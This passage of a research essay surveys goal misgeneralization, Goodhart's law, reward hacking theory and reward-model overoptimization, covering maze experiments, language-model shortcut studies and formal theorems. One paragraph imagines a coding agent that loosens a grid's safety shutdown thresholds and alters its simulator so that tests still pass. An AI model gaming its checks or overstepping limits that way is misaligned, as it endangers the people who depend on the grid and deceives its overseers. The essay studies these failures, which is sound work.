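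Each agent has an *actor*, which chooses moves, and a *critic*, which estimates how much reward will follow from a given position and so guides the actor's training. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates on 950 images with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor passed through the wall in all 114 cases where it got that far. The critic had learned to assign high value to the wall and the actor had learned to move right, but neither had learned to seek the coin.

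### Mazes, gems and keys

The same researchers trained an agent to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the agent still went to the corner. They also placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner and gradually enlarged the region. The agent did better in fully random mazes, but it kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

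A second maze experiment separated color from shape. The agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line in a random place, then tested in a maze with a yellow gem and a red line. When the red line didn't block the way to the gem, the agent went to the gem 89 percent of the time (n = 102). If the designers wanted it to seek lines, it had learned the wrong goal.

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze and found an explanation for this result that doesn't depend on agents generally learning color before shape. The agent receives each picture as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow has high values in both the red and green grids, so an agent can find a yellow line using only one of them. When the researchers replaced the red test line with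 a green one, many agents chose the line over the yellow gem, while others still chose the gem. These agents differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the starting weights and the training levels.

The choice of grid explained only part of the agents' behavior. An agent's preference between a green line and a red one accounted for 56 percent of the variation in how strongly it preferred the gem to the red line. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one competently and consistently chose a white gem over a yellow line. A result from a few agents may therefore not hold for another, even one trained in exactly the same way.

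In a third environment, the agent collected keys to open chests and received a reward only for opening chests. Langosco and colleagues trained it with twice as many chests as keys and tested it with twice as many keys as chests. In the test, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. It sometimes tried to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory. In training, collecting keys had been a good way to open more chests, and keys gave the agent a more frequent target than chests did.

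Researchers can partly predict which feature an agent will follow. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach colored shapes in mazes, most of them first on one goal and then on another. They then had every agent choose between objects in 276 pairs. They used some of each agent's choices to score the objects, and the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.7 percent of the remaining pairs. Shape usually mattered more than color, the opposite of what the yellow gem result suggested. Agents often kept preferences from the first stage of training after the second.

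Their model of this describes each object as a list x with a 1 for every feature it has and a 0 for every other. After training on a goal g, starting from zero, the value of another object relative to the goal is

(x · M g) / (g · M g)

The matrix M records how readily training raises the value of each feature and how much of that increase spills over to other features. Suppose M gives shape a weight of 4 and color a weight of 1, with no spillover. After training on a red cross, a blue cross has four fifths of the red cross's value and a red ring has one fifth. With 57 shared settings, the model described 298 agents well, and a version fitted only to agents with one stage of training also predicted the behavior of agents with two. However, all the agents used one type of network in one kind of maze, and each training recipe was run with only one seed.

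### Who chose the new inputs

In most of these tests, the researchers chose the new inputs without regard to what the agent had learned. When they moved the coin, for example, they would have given a different agent the same levels. The yellow gem resembles a molecular smiley face in that the agent treats it as a goal and designers who wanted lines would not. But the researchers drew the gem and put it in the maze, and no agent searched for or built false goals that its concept would accept.

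The agents do optimize, in that they find efficient routes to the goal they learned. But the CoinRun agent has the same moves in testing as in training, whereas the smile maximizer in the Arbital article fails because it gains a larger set of plans. The CoinRun agent does not exploit an evaluator's mistakes either. The critic is the closest thing to an evaluator in the experiment, and the actor ran straight past the point where the critic's estimate was highest. To test optimization pressure, researchers could use a program to design levels that maximize the critic's estimate, then count how many contain a coin the agent can reach.

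An agent can also cause a shift itself. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples while monsters chased it. It could also pick up shields, each of which destroyed a monster on contact. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present. When the researchers let the agent run for 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then collected fewer apples because it kept going after shields it no longer needed. A less capable agent might never have reached this new situation. But the monsters disappeared as a by-product of the agent defending itself, not because the agent sought out a world without monsters that its learned goal scored highly. The case is therefore closer to distribution shift than to optimization pressure.

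### Language models

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses the coin experiment to explain goal misgeneralization, but the same failure can occur in language models. In an early example that involved no reinforcement learning, Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten sample dialogues in which a computer evaluated expressions such as x + y − 3. Every expression had exactly two unknowns, and the computer asked for their values before answering. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but when there were none, it asked pointless questions, such as "What's 6?" for 6 + 2.

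In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) built a close counterpart to CoinRun. They turned school math problems into multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always option A, and trained language models on them with reinforcement learning. They then shuffled the options. The accuracy of Llama 3.1-8B fell from 82 to 31 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing, and it chose A 94 percent of the time. Larger models in the Qwen2.5 family kept most of their accuracy after the same training. Although the title refers to reward hacking, the reward was correct on every training question, so the models had no scoring error to exploit.

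Some of the models could still do the math. In one example, Qwen2.5-3B correctly worked out that the answer was 2, which was option D, and then answered A. A language model acting as judge classified 66 percent of this model's responses as sound reasoning followed by a wrong choice. The figure was 19 percent under a stricter check that looked only for the correct number at the end of the reasoning. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but both figures were far higher than after training with shuffled answers. As in CoinRun, the model kept much of its skill but used the wrong rule to choose.

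The habit also spread to other subjects. On 50 general-knowledge questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 77 percent of the time, up from 27 percent. The researchers also asked it to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work. It chose killing in 84 percent of 50 samples when that was option A, and never when it was option B. Further training with shuffled answers lowered the 84 percent only to 70 percent, although the same training restored several other models' performance on the math questions. This contrast between placements is convincing evidence that the model followed position, but a single question cannot show how widely the habit applies.

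Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, trained Qwen2.5-7B as an agent that could search the web or run Python code. The training data were 500 factual questions, for which search is useful, and 500 math problems, for which code is useful. In one run, they put an irrelevant tag resembling a web-index label in front of every factual question. When they later put the tag in front of school math problems, the agent searched the web on 40.1 percent of them, compared with 0.9 percent without the tag. Accuracy was nearly the same either way, at 83.0 and 84.4 percent, so a test that checked only the final answers would have missed most of the problem.

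Putting programming-related tags in front of the math problems in training did not produce a similar habit of running code on factual questions. The researchers attribute this to competence. During training the agent improved at factual questions but hardly at all at math, so it had no reliable use of code for the tag to trigger. Programming tags on the factual questions also had little effect, which suggests that the tag must also fit the tool. If competence is the cause, a system could become more prone to such shortcuts as it gets better at a task. But each condition had only one training run, and results in the maze experiments varied a lot with the random seed.

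These experiments show that goal misgeneralization occurs in language models and in agents built on them, but not how common it is in commercial training. The models are small by current standards, and the researchers planted the misleading features. Shah and colleagues had already pointed out this limitation in 2022 for their own examples, many of which they had designed to fail. They called for estimates of how often a feature that never varies in training causes a failure when it changes, and neither of the language-model experiments provides one.

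### How much variety training needs

The most direct remedy is to include training cases that separate the two features. Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 percent of training levels, and the agent then ran past it far less often. Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position only within the last 20 percent of the level. That made the coin a better guide to reward than the end of the level, and the agent learned to find coins anywhere. It succeeded even in the first 80 percent, where no training level had a coin and the bound therefore gave no guarantee.

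Other tasks need more. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of separating levels in three mazes of their own. Yang and colleagues varied how reliably a cue, an instruction to put the final answer in a certain format, accompanied questions that called for a search.

| Experiment | Source | Share of separating cases that was enough |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Langosco and colleagues | 2% (the smallest share tried) |
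| Cheese on a dish | Abdel Sadek and colleagues | about 1% |
| Cheese in a corner | Abdel Sadek and colleagues | about 10% |
| Keys and chests | Abdel Sadek and colleagues | about 10% |
| Answer-format cue and web search | Yang and colleagues | 30% of prompts with the cue (20% was too little) |

The 2 percent figure from CoinRun is therefore not a general rule. Designers also have to know which feature to vary. They can move the coin once they notice that it is always on the right, but any training set has many features that never change. Shah and colleagues give the example of a scheduling assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic, which learns to book restaurants instead of arranging meetings the way its user prefers.

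Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried to find the rare separating levels automatically. Their method uses a second program to look for levels with high *regret*, where the agent scores far below the best possible result, and trains the agent on them. An agent that always runs to the corner has high regret on levels where the cheese is elsewhere, so these levels soon become common in its training. The researchers prove that an agent within ε of the ideal result of this process is also within ε of the best possible score under any shift within the same set of levels.

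In practice, the method fell short of the ideal. The strongest version succeeded in all three mazes even when only one training level in 100,000 separated the goals, but it needed the exact best possible score for each level. With a rougher estimate of that score, the method did worse on keys and chests than ordinary training. When no training levels separated the goals, it worked only if the program could create some by editing other levels. The method searches for the agent's errors to protect the agent on later inputs that the search didn't cover, and it also requires a correct reward on every level the program finds.

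Yang and colleagues changed the reward instead. A language model judged whether each use of a tool was necessary, and the agent lost half a point for each unnecessary use. This almost eliminated the extra searches without reducing accuracy. It worked because the researchers knew which decision to supervise, and because the judge based its judgment on the question and the tool, regardless of the tag.

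Armstrong and colleagues used a method called *concept extrapolation*, which lets the system detect the ambiguity and have a person resolve it. Their agent first trained on levels with the coin at the right-hand end. It then explored 50 levels with the coin elsewhere, without reward, and recorded the first 50 steps of each. An algorithm compared these recordings with the training data and produced two possible goals, reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin. A person looked at one picture illustrating each goal and chose getting the coin. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps in the new levels, using its own estimate of that goal as the reward.

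It got the coin in 71.70 percent of 50,000 new levels, compared with 59.13 percent for the ordinary agent. A version that pursued the average of both goals without asking anyone reached 65.42 percent. Even the best of the three missed more than a quarter of the coins, though the paper describes the problem as solved. A score for an agent trained on randomly placed coins would help show how many of those misses were due to the wrong goal and how many to monsters and pits. The algorithm is also proprietary, which makes the result hard for others to check. Finally, the method needs recordings from the new setting before the agent's mistakes there matter. These are easy to get in a video game but may be impossible to get when the first unfamiliar situation is also dangerous.

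## Failure on inputs chosen for their high score

The CoinRun and maze agents failed on levels that researchers had chosen without regard to what the agents had learned. Under optimization pressure, the learned concept's scores determine which inputs are selected. An error too rare to show up in ordinary tests can then become the most likely result.

Suppose one picture in a million is not a smile but scores higher than every genuine smile. A program draws n pictures at random from the training distribution and keeps the one with the highest score, a procedure known as *best-of-n*. It returns a false positive whenever at least one of its draws is a false positive. If p is the share of false positives, the probability of this is

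1 − (1 − p)^n

A single draw has a one-in-a-million chance of being a false positive, but the highest-scoring of a million draws is a false positive about 63 percent of the time. This happens without any intent to deceive and without the program having any information about which pictures are errors. The program only compares scores, and it would return a real smile if one scored highest.

KL divergence measures how far this selection moves the distribution of outputs. It is the average, over the selected outputs, of the logarithm of how much more likely selection made each one. To calculate it for best-of-n, replace every score with its rank u, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. All ranks are equally likely before selection. The best of n draws has density n × u^(n−1), so a picture at the very top becomes n times as likely as before. If there are no ties, averaging the logarithm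 of this density gives

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

| Draws | Chance that the winner is a false positive | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 5.9 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 10.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 12.8 |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% | 15.1 |

Someone who tried the program with 1,000 draws would see it fail about once in 1,000 runs and might consider it safe. With 10 million draws it almost always fails, although the KL divergence less than triples.

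The limit on errors under distribution shift still applies. Best-of-n makes no picture more than n times as likely, so the error rate is at most n times the old one. For a million draws, that limit is 100 percent. An ordinary shift comes close to its limit only if the errors happen to be among the inputs that became more common, whereas best-of-n specifically makes the highest-scoring inputs more common. Quantilizers, which pick at random from a top-scoring share of the options, are one attempt to limit how much more likely any input becomes.

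The calculation depends on the false positives outscoring every genuine case, but it doesn't show that they do. Someone who expects a network's mistakes to receive only middling scores can reject that assumption. Evidence for it has to come from searches on real networks, such as the one that found meaningless images scoring 99.99 percent as digits.

### The optimizer's curse and Goodhart's Curse

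Selection can mislead even when no single estimate is biased. If someone estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate, that estimate is probably too high. Decision theorists call this the *optimizer's curse*. Similarly, in an auction where the bidders are right on average about what an item is worth, the winner probably overestimated it.

Arbital gives an example with ten actions whose estimated values have normally distributed errors. Five of the actions are worth $10 each, and their errors have a standard deviation of $2. The other five lose $20 each, and their errors have a standard deviation of $100. The action with the highest estimate is one of the losing five about 90 percent of the time. Its estimate averages about $100, but choosing it loses about $17 on average, compared with $5 for choosing an action at random.

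A chooser who knew which estimates were unreliable could discount them, and the paper that described the curse proposed such a correction. It requires a good prior estimate of how valuable actions usually are and a good estimate of how noisy each measurement is. Yudkowsky worries that a search over enough options will find some for which the correction is wrong.

*Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a statistical relationship tends to break down once people use it for control. IBM once paid programmers by the line of code, which gave them a reason to write longer programs. Goodhart's Curse, the tendency Yudkowsky saw in the smile maximizer, combines this law with the optimizer's curse.

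More information fixes only part of this problem. Suppose designers give an AI a formal target T, which it can't yet calculate exactly, and U is its current estimate of T. As the AI learns more, U approaches T, but any difference between T and what the designers value remains. Learning more may even remove a safeguard, since an AI that is unsure of its target has a reason to be cautious.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four ways in which optimizing a proxy can separate it from the goal:

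- *Regressional*: the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for the proxy also selects for noise.
- *Extremal*: selection leads to a region where the usual relationship no longer holds. An instrument that measures wind speed well in ordinary weather may give readings that are too low in a storm beyond its design limits.
- *Causal*: acting on the proxy changes its relationship to the goal. A teacher who alters grades raises the measure of learning without any learning.
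- *Adversarial*: another agent with its own goals exploits the proxy. In a story about colonial India, the British authorities paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to kill.

Only the adversarial variant requires a second party with its own goals. Molecular smiley faces fit the extremal variant best, because training covered human faces and the highest-scoring inputs lie outside that range. A machine that manufactures these smiley faces also resembles the teacher who alters grades.

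### When more selection still helps

Regressional Goodhart is mild if the noise is well behaved. Let U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. Suppose V and X are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. Among options with a proxy score of u, the average true value is

E[V | U = u] = u × σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_X²)

where σ_V² and σ_X² are the variances of the true value and the error. If the two variances are equal, half of any score is genuine on average. With both variances equal to 1, the best of 1,000 options scores about 4.6 and is worth about 2.3. The best of a million scores about 6.9 and is worth about 3.4. A perfect evaluator would have found an option worth about 4.9, so the proxy wastes some of the effort, but more selection always brings more true value.

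*When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, describes the proxy in this case as "inefficient" but "not doomed". *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that when errors are normally distributed, the correlation between proxy and goal among the top scorers falls toward zero, but extremely slowly.

This reassuring result requires the error to be normally distributed and independent of the true value. In the ten-action example, the errors were normal, but the worst actions had the noisiest estimates. That alone made choosing the action with the highest estimate worse than choosing at random.

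### Errors with heavy tails

Extreme errors are very rare under a normal distribution. Fewer than 1 percent of values more than four standard deviations above the mean are also more than five above it. A distribution has a *heavy tail* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. For example, if the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for every x above 1, then an eighth of the errors above any level greater than 1 are also above twice that level.

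An option's score here is the sum of this error and a normally distributed true value with a standard deviation of 1. The true value exceeds 20 with a probability below one in 10^88, whereas the error exceeds 20 with a probability of one in 8,000. Almost every option that scores above 20 therefore does so because of error, and its true value is close to average. Light selection raises the average true value of the selected options, but stronger selection brings it back to where it started. The post calls this "catastrophic Goodhart".

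A technical follow-up, *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, sets out the conditions, and *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) is a paper that develops the argument. The gains disappear if the error is independent of the true value and its tail is heavy, slightly better behaved than the definition of "heavy" requires, and heavier than the true value's tail by more than a linear factor. If the error's tail instead falls faster than any exponential and the true value has no upper bound, the expected true value grows without limit as selection gets stronger.

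As a safeguard, developers who train a language model to score well on a reward model usually penalize it for moving too far, in KL divergence, from the model it started as. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the scores have a heavy tail, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

For example, under the 1/x³ distribution, an error above one million has a probability of 10^−18. Suppose a policy raises this to 10^−5, or once in 100,000 outputs, and otherwise behaves as before. Errors above one million average 1.5 million, so the average score rises by 15. The KL divergence is only about 0.0003 nats, compared with 12.8 for the best of a million. If the true value has a light tail, its average can barely improve with such a small KL divergence.

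"Catastrophic" is a strong word for this outcome. Selection achieves nothing, but when error and true value are independent, the selected options are never worse on average than options picked at random.

Heavy tails are also an empirical assumption, which Kwa and colleagues tested on two reward models. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave 16,000 responses from a chat model scores that were approximately normally distributed. Its scores for random strings of text were harder to interpret. They then searched for strings with especially high scores. A policy that used the best string 1 percent of the time would move about 13 nats from the chat model and gain less than 0.03 points of reward, which is a small gain for such a large shift. However, they could search only a tiny fraction of the possible strings.

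Experiments with other reward models do find that true quality falls at high scores, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors there are not independent of quality. Their counterexample shows that when errors depend on true value, stronger selection can stop improving it, even if the errors are light-tailed and average zero for every true value. In the example, true value is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The evaluator makes errors, with a standard deviation of 2, only on options worth between −1 and 1, and judges all others perfectly. Nearly all of the very high scores come from these mediocre options, so the average true value of the selected options levels off as selection gets stronger. Kwa and colleagues give its limit as 0. The gains do stop, but the limit should be 1, because among these options, one worth 1 needs the least error to reach a given high score.

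The post itself calls independence a very strong assumption. Complicated plans, for instance, tend to have larger effects and to be harder to evaluate.

### Leaving something out of the goal

Error and value can also be linked because both depend on the same limited resources. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several attributes that people always want more of, where every increase uses up some of a fixed budget. A robot maximizes a proxy that includes only some of these attributes.

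If the robot's optimization settles on a final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its lowest possible level. If one were above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly without lowering the proxy and spend the freed budget on an attribute the proxy does mention. This would raise the proxy, so the original state would not have been the best one for the robot.

Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers value the sum of four amounts: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of these amounts can total at most 100. Suppose no amount can be negative, and the site starts with 2 units each of revenue and engagement quality and 6 each of diversity and well-being, for a total of 16. A system that maximizes only revenue and engagement quality can at first raise the total to as much as 20, with 5 units of each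 of the four. If it continues, it ends with about 7.1 units each of revenue and engagement quality and no diversity or well-being, for a total of 14.1.

Their second theorem gives a condition under which optimizing any such proxy eventually pushes utility below any given level, as long as an unmentioned attribute can fall far enough. For every level of utility, the set of states that satisfy the resource constraint and are at least that good, ignoring the minimum levels of the attributes, must be *compact*, which roughly means that one can't travel forever in any direction without leaving it. The guarantee fails if any of these sets isn't compact.

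In *Against Proxy Optimization* (forthcoming in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*), the philosopher Sven Neth concludes that this condition is too weak and too strong. It is too weak because attributes may not be able to fall far enough. In Neth's example, people value the sum of happiness x and beauty y, neither of which can be negative, and the budget is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. A machine that maximizes only happiness ends with a total of about 4.25, which is a loss if the world started with 3 of each but a small gain if it started with 2 of each. The condition is too strong because it excludes any utility function with a limit on how bad things can get, although proxies can clearly fail under such functions too.

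Neth proposes a replacement condition called *Actual Balance*. It holds if some attribute the proxy omits is currently above its minimum and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present. Maximizing the proxy must then eventually leave people worse off than doing nothing. Neth finds the condition plausible and so accepts the model's warning, though not its original justification. The result does not show how soon the harm begins.

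Both versions assume that reducing an unmentioned attribute always frees resources for a mentioned one, which is often false. A website that drives away its users will soon lose its advertising revenue, so maximizing long-term revenue can require protecting some of their well-being. The proxy also may not ignore the attribute entirely. A reward model trained on human preferences probably gives some weight to most things people care about, even if the weights are wrong. Neth acknowledges that proxies of this kind fall largely outside the model.

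### Can any imperfect reward be safe to maximize?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* when a proxy is safe to increase by any amount. They call a proxy *unhackable* if raising its expected total never lowers the expected total of the true reward. If an agent can choose any policy, including those that act at random, a proxy is unhackable only if one of the two rewards is constant or both rank all policies identically.

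A cleaning robot shows why random policies matter. An hour in the kitchen has a true reward of 3, an hour in the bathroom 2, and an idle hour 0. The proxy gives 3, 1 and 0, so it puts the three activities in the correct order. A robot that flips a coin each hour between cleaning the kitchen and doing nothing averages 1.5 per hour under both rewards. A robot that always cleans the bathroom gets a true reward of 2 per hour but a proxy reward of only 1, so the proxy wrongly ranks it below the robot that flips a coin.

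If the robot may choose only one activity and stay with it, switching activities never raises the proxy while lowering the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates a corrected version of the general result: apart from some degenerate cases, every finite set of policies has an unhackable proxy that is not constant and differs from the true reward. The impossibility theorem therefore depends on the agent having a continuous range of policies, and it does not apply if an engineer restricts the agent to a short list of approved ones. Even where the theorem applies, it establishes only that some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. It gives no reason to think that training will make that change, or that the loss will be large.

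*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, by Karwowski and colleagues, uses geometry to show when training on a proxy reward can lower the true reward. In a Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent acting step by step, a policy can be described by how often it leads to each combination of situation and action. The possible policies form a solid shape with flat faces, and each reward function is a direction in that space. Increasing the proxy moves the policy in the proxy's direction until it reaches a face. The policy then has to turn and move along the face, which can lower the true reward.

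Suppose the true rewards for kitchen work, bathroom work and idleness are now 2, 3 and 0, while the proxy gives 3, 2 and 0. The robot starts with a third of its time on each. The steepest increase in the proxy comes mostly from replacing idleness with kitchen work, until the robot spends 60 percent of its time in the kitchen, 40 percent in the bathroom and none idle. This raises its true reward from 1.67 to 2.4. With no idle time left, the robot can raise the proxy only by replacing bathroom work with kitchen work, and its true reward falls to 2 by the time it works only in the kitchen.

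The true reward rose at first because the two directions were less than 90 degrees apart, then fell because they were more than 90 degrees apart along the face. A designer who could bound the angle between the proxy and the true reward could stop training before such a turn, and Neth notes that Karwowski and colleagues suggest early stopping. This analysis assumes that the policy follows the steepest path, which may not happen when a large neural network is trained. Some turns are also harmless. If the true reward had also favored the kitchen over the bathroom, it would have kept rising.

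### How much a safe objective must contain

These results concern when a proxy fails, but most don't establish whether the failure is merely disappointing or disastrous. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, March 2026) addresses disastrous failures, for objectives that score outcomes and ignore how the agent brought them about. The designer's true reward r* gives each outcome a value between −1 and 1. The designer fixes a proxy reward r̂ in advance and gives it to the agent, which then learns exactly how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

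The paper compares the result with two reference values. The *contemporary value* is the best expected result of a policy chosen with no information about the environment or the true reward. The *primordial value* is the expected result when a capable agent maximizes the best available reward function that contains no information about what the designer wants. The researchers expect the primordial value to be far lower, and they call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between the two.

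Their main theorem gives the least information about r* that r̂ must contain to keep performance at or above the threshold:

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1 / p_att) × d(V†, V̄ + σ̄/2)

Here I is the number of bits of information the proxy contains about the true reward. V† is the threshold, V̄ is the primordial value, which they assume is not negative, and σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward in the primordial case. The function d is the KL divergence between two biased coins that land heads with those two probabilities. Finally, p_att is the *attainability* of the easiest outcome to reach, which is the chance that a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over possible environments.

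A simplified version explains the factor 1/p_att. All outcomes are divided at random into L groups, only one of which will turn out to be attainable. The designer has to fix the proxy before learning which group that is. The agent will choose the outcome with the highest proxy score in the attainable group, so the proxy needs to rank a safe outcome first in nearly every group. Information about one group is useless for the others, so the designer has to supply about L times as much as for a single group.

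For example, if the threshold is 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.001, the coin term is about 4 bits. If even the easiest outcome is attainable in only one of every billion environments, the proxy needs at least 4 billion bits. A person's choice between two responses provides at most one bit, so getting that many bits this way would take at least 4 billion comparisons. But 4 billion bits is only half a gigabyte, far less than the text used to train a language model, some of which conveys what people value.

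Marklund and colleagues consider much larger quantities. They suggest that specifying one safe outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that a plan might need millions or billions of such outcomes. The argument that this requirement is prohibitive depends on these figures, which are illustrations rather than measurements.

### Why random behavior is safe in this model

An agent with no information about its environment cannot do much damage. A robot whose network has random weights will probably fall over and lie there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Random changes to the software would rarely get past review, but a highly capable agent rewarded for few outages and passing simulation tests could loosen the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator so that the tests still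 pass. This would raise its score and risk a major blackout.

The model assumes, rather than derives, that random behavior is harmless. In the simplified version, the assumption is that safe policies are more common than safe outcomes. This is reasonable for a robot on the floor, but less so for one flying an aircraft. Without the assumption, the contemporary value might be no higher than the primordial value, leaving no gap in which to place the threshold.

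The theorem also requires the rewards of different outcomes to be independent and identically distributed. Learning that one outcome is good then gives no information about any other, even one that differs only in the position of a coffee cup. No smile detector could work in such a world, because it couldn't generalize from its training photographs. The researchers acknowledge this limitation and prove a second theorem in which outcomes fall into known groups. All outcomes in a group have the same reward, and the rewards of different groups are independent. The bound has the same form but uses the attainability of a group instead of a single outcome.

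They argue that this does little to reduce the requirement, because similar outcomes are about equally attainable. In the extreme case, either everything in a group is attainable or nothing is, so a group is no easier to reach than any of its members. This is the weakest step, because a group can be very broad. "People are alive and free to run their own affairs" covers an enormous variety of outcomes, and a capable agent could probably reach at least one of them in almost any environment. If a group like this has the same reward throughout, its attainability is close to 1 and the bound falls to a few bits. People who think human values are fragile will answer that such a broad group contains terrible outcomes as well as good ones. The two sides then disagree about how many independent facts determine whether an outcome is good, which the theorem doesn't settle.

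Three other assumptions are open to challenge. The first is that the true reward is independent of which outcomes are attainable, but human preferences evolved in a world that could satisfy many of them. The second is that the proxy stays fixed, but Marklund and colleagues suggest updating it as the agent acts. The third is that the agent fully maximizes its proxy, but it is disputed whether trained systems maximize their own evaluations at all.

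A third theorem, called *Goldilocks' Law*, concerns agents that optimize less strongly. No matter how few bits the designer can supply, some proxy and some level of optimization pressure together do better than the contemporary value. The only substantive condition is that some of the best uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others. The theorem guarantees that a safe and useful level exists, but doesn't show the designer how to find it.

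### Measuring a catastrophe

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, later replaced the two reference values. They now see a problem in defining catastrophe by what an agent with an unrelated goal would do, because this requires knowing what such an agent is likely to achieve. The new *baseline value* is the value of what happens if nobody deploys the agent. The *orthogonal value* is the value of a future that is independent of human preferences and follows the simplest possible probability distribution. In the video game Minecraft, this might mean a random block at every position in the world, which would erase any city the players had built.

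Performance V is catastrophic to degree η, a number from 0 to 1, if

V ≤ η × (orthogonal value) + (1 − η) × (baseline value)

In one example, a small grid world, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. An agent that achieves 3.9 has lost half of the baseline value, so its performance is catastrophic to degree 0.5. Knocking over a vase is harmful, but its degree is close to 0. A malicious agent could do far worse than the orthogonal value, but the definition is meant for systems that do harm while pursuing something else.

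This change barely affects the March theorem. When rewards are independent and identically distributed, any outcome chosen without information about human preferences has the same expected reward, so the primordial and orthogonal values are equal. In more realistic settings they may differ, and the theorem would need a new proof.

The definition also separates the earlier results by severity. Heavy-tailed, independent error only returns performance to its level before selection, which isn't catastrophic at all provided the unselected system was about as good as having no system. The cleaning robot lost some of its gains but still ended above its starting point. A galaxy of molecular smiley faces would destroy nearly everything people value, so its degree of catastrophe would be close to 1.

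## Experiments that optimize against learned reward models

Nobody has built the machine Hibbard proposed, but companies that train chatbots use a small-scale version of the same design. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two responses to a prompt and choose the better one. Engineers train a network, the reward model, on many thousands of these choices, then train the chatbot to write responses that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is the nearest working counterpart to the 2008 smile recognizer, because it learns a concept from labels and then becomes another system's target. Yudkowsky's superintelligence could raise its score by rebuilding the galaxy, whereas a chatbot in training can do so only by writing something.

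A reward model gives each response a number. For two responses with scores r₁ and r₂, training adjusts the network so that

1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

matches how often people choose the first. A response that scores one point higher should win about 73 percent of the time. Only differences between scores matter, so researchers can put the zero point wherever they like.

### A model in place of people

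Measuring how far one can optimize against a reward model before quality falls requires reliable judgments of quality at every stage, and human judgments are expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion weights and treated its scores as true quality. They labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as better. They set aside a tenth of the pairs and trained proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights, on the rest.

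They then optimized the responses of a language model with 1.2 billion weights against each proxy and tracked the gold score. They did this with best-of-n and with reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself. Under both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimization by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the original language model. They set the original model's average score to zero and found that two simple formulas describe the gold score R:

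best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α governs the early gain, and β governs how quickly further optimization erodes it. Their values depend on the method and the proxy.

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), where the gold score is α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but that is the value of d at the peak.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, which is zero when log d = α/β − 1.

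| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | α/2β | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | α²/4β | β × e^(α/β − 1) |
| Distance d at which the whole gain is gone | α/β | e^(α/β) |

Suppose α is 0.8 and β is 0.16 for best-of-n. The gold score peaks at 1 when d is 2.5, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 draws. Under the formula, the whole gain is lost at 25 nats, which would take about 200 billion draws. Best-of-n therefore requires a very large amount of compute long before it does much damage. Reinforcement learning doesn't have this limit, because without a penalty its KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

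Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 draws (about 10 nats). The evidence for the reinforcement learning formula is weaker. They picked it from several candidates because it fitted and extrapolated best, and it can't be right for very light optimization because its slope at zero is infinite. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores.

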